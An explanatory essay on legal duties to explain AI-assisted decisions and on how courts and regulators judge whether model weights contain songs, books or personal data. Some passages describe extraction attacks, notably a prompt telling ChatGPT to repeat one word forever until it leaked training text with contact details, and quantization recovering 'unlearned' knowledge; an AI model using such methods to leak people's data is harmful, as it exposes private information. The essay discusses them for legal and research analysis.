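Anyone can read the rule, and a comment can record which label it came from and when. The program has to use this rule because it contains no other. If the FDA changes the threshold, an engineer changes one number. The hospital doesn't need a language model for this decision and arguably shouldn't let one make it.

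However, hospitals want assistants for more than thresholds, and nobody has shown how to build a model that can discuss any patient's treatment in ordinary language and is also simple enough to read. A model that is understandable by design doesn't guarantee better decisions either. The sonographers saw examples that were part of how their model worked, and the benefit was still uncertain.

A hospital could combine the language model with the written rule. The model would find the drug and the latest eGFR in the patient's notes, and the rule would compare the eGFR with 30. The model could still make mistakes, such as picking up an eGFR of 28 from a hospital stay two years ago, when the patient was severely dehydrated. If the assistant displays the value with its date and a link to the note, the clinician can see that it is out of date before she stops the metformin.

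## What must be explained when a legal decision rests on an AI system?

If the clinician stops the metformin, the patient may want an explanation too. Some laws give rights to people affected by a decision, and courts have their own rules about what they may rely on.

In the EU, the most important of these rights is in Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people ask an organization that makes automated decisions about them for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The right covers at least decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Someone whose loan application was rejected automatically could use it, but probably not a patient whose clinician read the system's advice, checked the label and made up her own mind.

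### A refusal over ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading judgment on what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had calculated by computer that she was not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company replied that trade secrets protected it from having to tell CK more. It had essentially given her a score and said that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court held in 2019 that this was insufficient. The city authorities then declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had done enough, so CK went to court again.

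The company's information also appeared to be false. It suggested that her credit standing was very good, while her actual profile rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert advising the Vienna court said that CK needed her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

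Dun & Bradstreet supplied only the score, and the operator refused the contract. The SCHUFA judgment (2023) had already dealt with this arrangement. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that credit scoring itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding on a contract.

The Court ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. People have a right to contest automated decisions, and they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons. The explanation must let CK understand which of her data the company used, and the company must provide it even if the system is complex.

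However, the Court did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that used a neural network therefore could not comply by sending the applicant the network's weights.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must cover how the system used CK's data. A plausible explanation of why lenders refuse people like her would not be enough if the system had done something else. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the result that Dun & Bradstreet gave her, the company has to explain how it reached the profile it actually used.

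A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow this. An expert could read an ordinary scoring formula for the judge in private, but the weights of a neural network would help the judge very little. Permission to run the same version of the model on test cases would be much more useful, but the judgment doesn't discuss this.

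### Telling someone what would have changed the result

The Court suggested a simpler way to explain profiles like CK's, by telling the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company can produce this kind of counterfactual explanation without understanding how its model works internally, as the hospital can by varying a patient's eGFR.

Counterfactuals can be true and still leave out something important. Suppose a lender's model refuses people who earn less than €2,000 a month and live in certain postcodes. An applicant earns €1,900 and lives in one of them:

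| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Refused |
| Her income rises to €2,000 | Approved |
| She moves to a postcode that is not on the list | Approved |

The lender could write that the applicant would have got the loan with another €100 a month. That is correct, but it leaves out the postcode, which she might well want to challenge. The Court's standard would probably require the lender to mention both, because the model used both. The applicant couldn't discover the omission from the letter. An authority that could run the model would find it quickly if there were only two inputs, but with 200, nobody could try every combination.

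### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right, which doesn't require that a computer made the decision alone. It applies if four conditions hold:

1. An organization took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. (Systems for critical infrastructure are an exception.)
2. The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
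3. The person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
4. EU law does not already give her this right elsewhere.

Annex III includes certain systems for recruitment, policing and the courts. It also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. A medical device generally counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so Article 86 would probably not help the metformin patient.

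The organization must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank, for example, could state that an employee saw a score of 41, that the bank normally refuses applicants below 50 and that the employee found no reason for an exception. Good records can show most of this. The article requires an explanation of how the score affected the decision, which is easier to give than an explanation of what inside the model produced the score.

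The start date of this right is not entirely clear. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the amendments of July 2026 postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so by that account it kept the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026.

But Article 6, which classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A bank could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that the annex already lists the system, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay it. The bank's argument seems at least plausible. Even if it fails, the developer's duty to give the bank information for interpreting the system's output is also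 postponed. Until December 2027, someone who wants to know why a computer refused her credit has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, has explained that these must be the principal reasons and must accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". Like the GDPR, these rules concern how information is used in a decision.

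Even with a simple points system, there can be more than one accurate answer. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods of choosing the reasons. Under one, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. Under another, it compares her with all applicants. With invented numbers:

| | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
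|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 38 |
| Payment history | 15 | 24 | 27 |

Compared with people who barely passed, an applicant lost 5 points on income and 9 on payment history, so payment history ranks first. Compared with everyone, she lost 18 and 12, so income ranks first. SHAP scores depend on the choice of baseline in much the same way.

A neural network has no table of points to subtract, so the lender would have to estimate each factor's contribution. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that users can't reliably predict from SHAP or integrated gradients scores what would happen if one factor changed a little. A letter based on such scores might list income as the main reason even when a somewhat higher income would have made no difference.

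In May 2022 the CFPB told lenders that they may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The status of the regulator's guidance became uncertain in May 2025, when the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents during a review, although SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 with the same message as the 2022 circular. This may be a mix-up with the 2022 circular, which was numbered 2022-03.

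Lenders gain little from the uncertainty, because the duty comes from the Act and the regulation. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the core changes described in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination claims, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes. The changes took effect on July 21 and face a court challenge, according to National Law Review's *Interagency Special Purpose Credit Program Statement Rescinded*.

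One of these changes makes a complete list of reasons more valuable. An applicant can no longer rely on Regulation B to challenge a neutral factor, such as a postcode, just because it has a worse effect on one racial group. She would have to show that the lender intended it as a proxy for race, which is very difficult if she doesn't know the lender used it.

### A risk score that the defendant could not inspect

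In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known US judgment on the subject, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required less explanation for a criminal sentence than was required for a phone contract. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting. The report prepared for the judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, and the scores rated him high risk. He received six years in prison and five of supervision. The developer kept its method secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how the program weighed its inputs.

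The court upheld the sentence. Loomis could check his own answers to the program's questions and the public record of his offences. The score was only one consideration, and the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. But the court ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings stating, among other things, that the method is secret and that no completed study had validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

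Checking the inputs is worthwhile because a wrong conviction count could change the score, but the defendant can't learn from this whether the program treats a correct count reasonably. The judge's assurance about how much the score influenced the sentence is also weak evidence. Nobody can repeat the sentencing without the score, and in experiments doctors move towards a system's advice after seeing it.

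The secrecy may also have been unnecessary. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS with a simple formula on records of defendants in Florida. The formula, which used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, predicted correctly for about 67% of defendants, and COMPAS for about 65%. Two equally accurate models can be wrong about different people, and records of new arrests partly reflect where the police look. Still, the result supports Rudin's case for readable models, since a defendant could see exactly how a two-factor formula had scored him and challenge it.

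### Can test results replace an explanation?

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule covers an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, for example through a technician who only ran the system. That party usually has to show only that the output is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026).

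Proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 standards to machine-generated evidence. It is not in force and may never be. The advisory committee that drafted it published a version in August 2025 and received mixed comments. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes critics' concerns that the rule might cover routine evidence such as location data, or that poorer parties could not afford the technical experts.

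In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but decided not to move it forward, its chair reported (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that experts who addressed the committee in October struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary software output. By November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

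The draft is still worth reading because its explanatory note deals directly with systems that nobody can explain. In most such cases, it says, the judge should find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this if an expert shows how the developers trained the system and if, for example, validation studies establish a low error rate. Furman lists several things for the judge to consider:

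- whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether independent evaluators and the other party have access to the system;
- whether the other party has enough information about how and why it works.

An error rate is convincing only if the test that measured it resembles the way the system was used in the case. Suppose a face recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in 1,000 comparisons. If the police compare one image with photos of 100,000 people who don't include the culprit, they should expect about 100 false matches. Even an accurate study of single comparisons would therefore be little help in judging whether they have charged the right man.

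Test results can therefore replace an account of the model's inner workings when someone is deciding whether to trust a kind of output, but CK can't learn from them why the company refused her. A scoring system could be right about 98% of applicants and still be wrong about her.

An Ontario committee has proposed that parties who use AI-generated evidence disclose the system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The prompts would be especially useful because the other party could rerun them with a fact changed, if it had the same version of the model.

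### How often are legal research tools wrong?

Lawyers also use AI to research the law. These products usually combine a language model with a search of court decisions, and some publishers advertised that this would prevent invented citations.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the claim with just over 200 questions they had written, registering their plan before they ran them. Some were ordinary research questions, and others depended on a particular court or date, asked for a simple fact about a case or contained a false assumption. The researchers put the questions to three commercial tools in 2024 and graded by hand whether each answer was correct and whether the cited sources supported it. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or if it wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Refusals and answers without proper citations counted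 as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 17% | about 46% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it seldom gave a complete answer. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions without a legal database, so searching one did help.

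In an error much like the outdated metformin rule, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The researchers chose many questions because they expected them to be hard, so a lawyer with ordinary questions might see fewer errors. The products have also changed since 2024.

Newer tests of other products have had better results. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, randomly assigned 127 law students to do legal tasks using Vincent AI (a search-based tool), OpenAI's o1-preview model or no AI. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview led to more. Later in 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests language models, compared three legal tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on about 200 research questions. The AI systems scored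 between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal tools but did worse on source quality. Neither Lexis nor Westlaw took part, so the test doesn't show whether the tools in the table have improved.

A score near 78% also gives little information about which kind of error remains. An invented case is easy to catch, because a lawyer or a simple program can look up the citation and find nothing. A real case passes this check even if it doesn't support the claim, so someone has to read the judgment and, if it does support the claim, confirm that no later court has overruled it. As search-based tools get better at citing real cases, the errors that remain will probably be the ones that take longer to find.

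### The lawyer has to read the case

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases existed but did not contain the words he quoted, many did not discuss the topic, and a few did not exist. The lawyer had written his briefs, used ChatGPT to improve them and run the results through other AI programs to check for mistakes, but he had not read the cases as cited in the final text.

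The court fined him $10,000 and held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation before filing, whatever its source. It also refused to make him pay the other side's legal costs, partly because their lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either.

This duty requires the lawyer to check that a quotation from ChatGPT appears in the cited case and supports the argument, but not to explain why ChatGPT produced it. That makes the duty one of the easiest to meet, however opaque the model is, although reading the cases uses up some of the time the tool saved. Federal courts already treat a lawyer's signature as a statement that the legal arguments rest on reasonable inquiry. Baker Botts reported that in October 2026 a committee considered adding a specific certification about AI, but that its own agenda materials included a recommendation against it.

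### Which duties can be met?

| Duty | What it concerns | What can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Use of the person's data in the result | A readable model, or counterfactual tests if the inputs are few |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Use of the system's output in the decision | Records of the procedure |
| Regulation B | Use of each factor in the refusal | A points system; for a complex model, only estimates |
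| *Loomis* | Content of the inputs, and warnings about the method | Records and validation studies |
| Draft Rule 707 | Reliability, including the origin of the training data | Validation studies and training records |
| Lawyer's duty to verify | Content of the cited case | Reading it |

None of these duties requires anyone to identify the training documents behind a single decision, which nobody can do reliably for a large model. Copyright and data-protection disputes about what a model contains raise different questions.

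Suppose a bank let a language model decide applications by reading each applicant's letter. The bank could change the income, job or address in a letter and run the model again to find some changes that would have altered the result. But the result could also depend on the letter's tone, its spelling mistakes or the applicant's name, and the bank could never test every combination. At present, it could not give a complete account of the principles the model had actually applied, and the model's own explanation wouldn't provide one either.

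Under EU law, a system's complexity doesn't excuse the bank from explaining its decisions, and the CFPB took the same position in 2022. A bank that can't explain its decisions therefore has to make them another way. As with the metformin rule, it could use the language model to find the numbers in the letter and a published points system to make the decision. The applicant could then correct a wrong number and work out her new score herself.

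## How have courts and regulators decided what a model contains?

Copyright and data-protection disputes often depend only on what a model contains. A song's owner, for example, may have a claim because a model contains the song, even if the model never affects a decision about anyone. Since nobody can find a song by inspecting the weights, courts have had to rely on other evidence, mostly the models' outputs.

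### Nine German songs

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in its favour. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, for the lyrics of a song, then for the chorus and the verses. Without searching the web, the chatbot returned versions that contained changes but were clearly recognizable.

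The court's reasoning was short:

1. Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data.
2. Very simple questions brought them back in recognizable form.
3. The lyrics are too long and complex for this to have happened by chance.
4. The models therefore contain them.

OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs. To show that this was possible, it gave the chatbot a riddle with 13 parts, such as finding another word for "without breath" and calculating 6 times 6. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because OpenAI's riddle had steered the model to the words one by one, while GEMA's questions supplied little more than a title.

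GEMA's setup wasn't entirely neutral either, because it had told some versions of the chatbot that they were experts who knew all song lyrics. But this is a weak objection to the finding that the lyrics were in the model, since such an instruction can't supply them.

### A copy that nobody can point to

Under German case law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to people, directly or with technical help. OpenAI argued that its models store no training text. It said that the weights reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset, and that the probabilities of particular words arise only when the model processes a prompt.

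The court left open how memorization works and held that the mechanism made no difference. An MP3 file is a copy of a song although it leaves out much of the sound, and some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. GEMA therefore didn't have to identify a separate block of data in the weights. It was enough that the model could generate probable sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduced the lyrics.

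The two-drug memory *W* shows why this is reasonable. It returned approximately the metformin value, even though nobody could say which of its numbers held that value.

In one passage, the court states that training incorporated the lyrics completely into the weights, but the evidence doesn't establish this because the outputs were altered versions. GEMA argued that the models held the exact text and that random token selection introduced the mistakes. This may be true, but comparing the outputs with the originals can't confirm it. The ruling doesn't depend on it, because recognizable parts of a lyric are enough for infringement.

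Because of its finding about what the model contained, the court also ruled that OpenAI could not rely on an exception in EU law that lets developers copy works for automated analysis. It held that the exception covers copies made to assemble the training data, but not copies that remain in the model.

TechnoLlama's commentary *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* objects to describing models as storing works. It argues that authors have an exclusive right over reproduction, not memorization, so what matters is that a model can reproduce a work. The distinction matters in practice because the Munich order prohibits copies in the model separately from copies in the output, so a filter that blocked every lyric would address only the prohibition on output.

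Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported in April that OpenAI says the ruling rests on a misunderstanding and that its models store no copies that someone could simply retrieve. The ruling was still under appeal on August 19, 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

### Six melodies

On July 31, 2026, the same chamber ruled mostly in GEMA's favour against the music generator company Suno. This case was about the music of six songs, not their lyrics. GEMA's staff entered the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. According to the court's press release, reproduced in DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, the recordings contained recognizable original elements of the songs, and the court again ruled out chance as the explanation for the similarities. Suno had argued that any similarities came from statistical patterns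 and from prompts that narrowed the range of possible results.

The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* disputes the court's description of these prompts as simple and open-ended, since the full lyrics and the title make it fairly clear which song the user wants. That is a good point about who should be responsible for the output, but it is less convincing as an argument that the model doesn't store the song. Lyrics influence where the stresses fall, but they don't contain the tune, so the melody must still come from the model.

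The number of attempts matters more. The judgment, LG München I (2026), records that GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and 4 times for "Mambo No. 5". Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so the first song had 352 chances. GEMA chose the recording that showed the infringement most strikingly, although it said that others infringed too. Suppose the model produced such a close match only 1% of the time. The probability of getting at least one would be

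1 − 0.99³⁵² ≈ 97%

The chosen recording is therefore little evidence of how often an ordinary user would hear the song. It can still prove storage if the match is too long and specific to occur by chance in 352 attempts. Whether a match could be chance is easier to judge for a page of lyrics than for a melody, because unrelated songs often share short musical phrases.

Suno has announced that it will appeal, according to Mondaq.

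### Photographs in an English court

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court of England and Wales reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Getty, a photo agency, had sued the developer of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's pictures. The judge held that the model's weights were not an "infringing copy".

During the trial, Getty dropped two of its copyright claims against Stability AI. It dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and the claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question. The remaining copyright claim relied on UK rules about importing and dealing in an "article" that is an infringing copy. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can be an article. But she held that an infringing copy has to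 be a copy, and that these weights had never contained Getty's photographs.

Getty had not argued that they did. It argued instead that making the model involved copying the photographs, so the model would have been an infringing copy if Stability AI had made it in the UK. The judge rejected this reading of the statute, but in December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on the point.

| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *GEMA v Suno* | *Getty v Stability AI* |
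|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about the weights | They contain the lyrics | They contain the music | Making them involved copying |
| Evidence from outputs | Recognizable lyrics | Recognizable melodies | Getty had dropped its claim about outputs |
| Ruling on the weights | Copies | Copies | Not an infringing copy |

The courts probably reached different conclusions mostly because the parties argued different things, and the statutes seem to matter less. EU law covers copying "in any form", and the UK Act covers storing a work in any medium by electronic means, so an English court could find that weights contain a copy if someone proved it. The Munich judges had outputs that matched the works. The English judge had no dispute about storage to resolve, so her judgment is poor evidence that image models never store pictures.

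Stable Diffusion can store some of its training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) generated 175 million images using the captions of 350,000 pictures repeated especially often in its training data. They found about 100 near-copies, a tiny share. Still, a photographer whose picture was among them would have had evidence much like GEMA's.

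Some disagreement would remain even then. The English judge described the weights as the product of learned patterns, much as OpenAI and Suno did in Munich, but the Munich court thought a model could both learn patterns and contain a copy.

The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union may clarify parts of the law in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian case that the Munich court mentioned. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, urge the Court to be cautious. The Court may not say much about weights, because the dispute, as described in Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, is about a chatbot that gets its text by searching for online articles.

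### Measuring how much of a book a model holds

Researchers with access to a model's weights don't have to wait for it to produce a passage, because they can calculate how likely it is to do so. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) did this for whole books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. (The Munich court cited earlier work by Cooper on memorization.) Their method has three steps:

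1. Cut the book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens of a passage.
3. Multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each of the next 50 tokens.

*P*(passage) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 98.6%, it will reproduce the whole passage about half the time. If it gives each one 50%, which would be good for ordinary prose, the chance is about one in a quadrillion. A model that reproduces a passage half the time is therefore very unlikely to be doing so by lucky guessing.

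Cooper and colleagues found that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 could reproduce 42% of the first Harry Potter book at this standard, compared with 4.4% for an earlier Llama model of similar size. Llama 3.1 could reproduce 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. Most of the models they tested had not memorized most of the books. A judge therefore needs a measurement for the particular work and model, rather than a general claim that language models do or don't store their training data.

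The percentages depend on how the test is designed. It counts only exact matches, so the 42% leaves out passages with even one changed word. But it also gives the model 50 tokens of the original, which few users would type in. A high score also doesn't show where the text came from. The model could have learned a famous page from quotations on fan websites instead of from the book.

### When nothing comes back

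A long, exact reproduction can prove that a model contains a text, but failing to get one doesn't prove the text is absent. If a model reproduces a passage once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts will miss it about 90% of the time. The tester may also have prompted the model with the wrong opening words, or the developer may have trained the model to refuse.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that a failure to extract training text from a model can be misleading. ChatGPT rarely repeated training text in response to ordinary prompts. But when the researchers told it to repeat a single word forever, it sometimes stopped after a while and began to produce training text, including people's contact details. They collected more than 10,000 examples for about $200. Someone testing the chatbot in the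 normal way would not have thought of this prompt, and it is impossible to try them all.

In the OpenAI case, the Munich court wrote that a model's weights can count as a copy of a work even if people need special knowledge or full access to the weights to make the work perceptible. A developer before that court could therefore not rely on the fact that its chatbot normally refuses to output song lyrics.

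### Was the document in the training data?

When nobody can extract a text, someone may still use a membership test to try to show that the developer trained on it. The simplest version calculates the model's average loss per token on the document,

average loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and treats a low value as a sign of membership, because training lowers the loss on the documents it uses. The hospital could apply this to the old metformin label if it had access to the token probabilities.

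However, a low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict. A model trained on some metformin labels would also have a low loss on the others, because their wording is so similar. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several such methods and found that in most settings they did barely better than guessing. Large models are trained on most documents only once or a few times, so any one document leaves little trace.

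A court would also need to know how often the test wrongly indicates that a developer trained on a document. To measure that, researchers need documents that are known not to be in the training data but otherwise resemble the disputed one. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such documents are usually unavailable. Researchers often use texts published after the model's training instead, but then the test may only detect that the texts are newer.

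Even a perfect membership test would prove less than a reproduced passage. It would show that the developer used the old label in training, but the model might have retained nothing specific from it. In the OpenAI case, the Munich court didn't have to deal with these problems because OpenAI agreed that the lyrics were in its training data. In a dispute where the developer admits nothing, a long exact match would usually be evidence that the developer trained on the text and that the model retained it.

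### Does a model contain personal data?

Data-protection authorities face the same difficulty in deciding whether a model's weights contain personal data. If the weights do, the GDPR applies to storing the model as well as to training and using it.

In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in *Discussion Paper: Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that training splits a name into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships, and that no single number refers to a person. It acknowledged that a model can produce personal data, but thought that this didn't prove storage, and that deliberately extracting training data might take too much effort to count as a reasonably likely way of identifying someone. In its view, the GDPR still applies to training and to the system's inputs and outputs.

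The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, disagreed with such a general rule in *Opinion 28/2024*, from December 2024. It said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must both be very unlikely, taking into account all the means that someone could reasonably be expected to use:

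- that anyone could extract training data about people directly from the model;
- that anyone could obtain such data from its answers, deliberately or by accident.

The developer has to support its claim with records showing, for example, how it removed personal data before training and how well the model resisted extraction attempts.

The Board's approach fits the evidence better. Computers turn every text into numbers, so the fact that weights are numbers can't settle what a model contains, and Nasr and colleagues recovered real contact details in their experiments. The Munich judges were applying copyright law, which has its own definitions, but they rejected much the same factual argument that the Hamburg authority accepted.

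The Board's test is harder to apply than Hamburg's rule because it gives no figure for how unlikely disclosure must be. Suppose a model reveals a patient's diagnosis once in 10,000 relevant questions. This will probably never happen if only hospital staff use the model and ask 20 such questions a year, but it will happen about ten times a year if the model is public and people ask 100,000.

### Asking to see or delete a record

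The GDPR lets people ask an organization for a copy of their personal data and, under certain conditions, demand that it correct or delete the data. If the metformin patient asks the hospital what its assistant holds about her, staff can search the store of patient notes and print the results. If the developer had also trained the model on her records, staff could not search the weights in the same way. They could ask the model about her, but its answer might omit details it had memorized and include made-up ones.

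Her request would cover only the stored records, the inputs and the outputs on the Hamburg view, but on the Board's view it might also cover the model, unless the developer can show that the model is anonymous. The Board adds that an authority may order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to delete the dataset or even the whole model.

Developers often block an output instead. In 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date in the model but could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, which would also suppress other information about him. Blocking an output may prevent harm, but it does not change the model's weights.

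### How would anyone know that it was gone?

OpenAI told the Munich court that making a model "unlearn" particular content was impossible at the current state of research. Retraining from scratch without that content works but is far too expensive to do for every request, so researchers have developed cheaper methods that adjust the existing weights until the model no longer gives the unwanted answer.

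A model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain it. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used editing methods such as ROME to delete facts from models, then tried to recover them from the models' intermediate layers and from answers to reworded questions. Their attacks succeeded up to 38% of the time. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that simply rounding a model's weights, which engineers often do to save memory, can also bring information back. Models treated with certain unlearning methods retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The unlearning had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding undid most of the changes.

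An auditor testing for deletion therefore has the same problem as someone who tries and fails to extract a song. Each failed attempt makes it somewhat more likely that the record is gone, but the next prompt or change to the model could still recover it.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with a record and training without it can lead to practically the same weights, because other examples can push the weights in the same direction. When that happens, inspecting the weights can't prove whether the developer used the record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to verify the procedure by checking which data went into the training run and what the program did with them.

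Even verified retraining removes only the records that someone found. If the patient's kidney specialist sent the same note to her family doctor and both copies were in the training data, deleting one would leave the other. The hospital can avoid most of these problems by not training the model on patient notes. Staff can then delete the note from the store, along with its embedding and any summaries of it, and search the store again to check whether anything is left.
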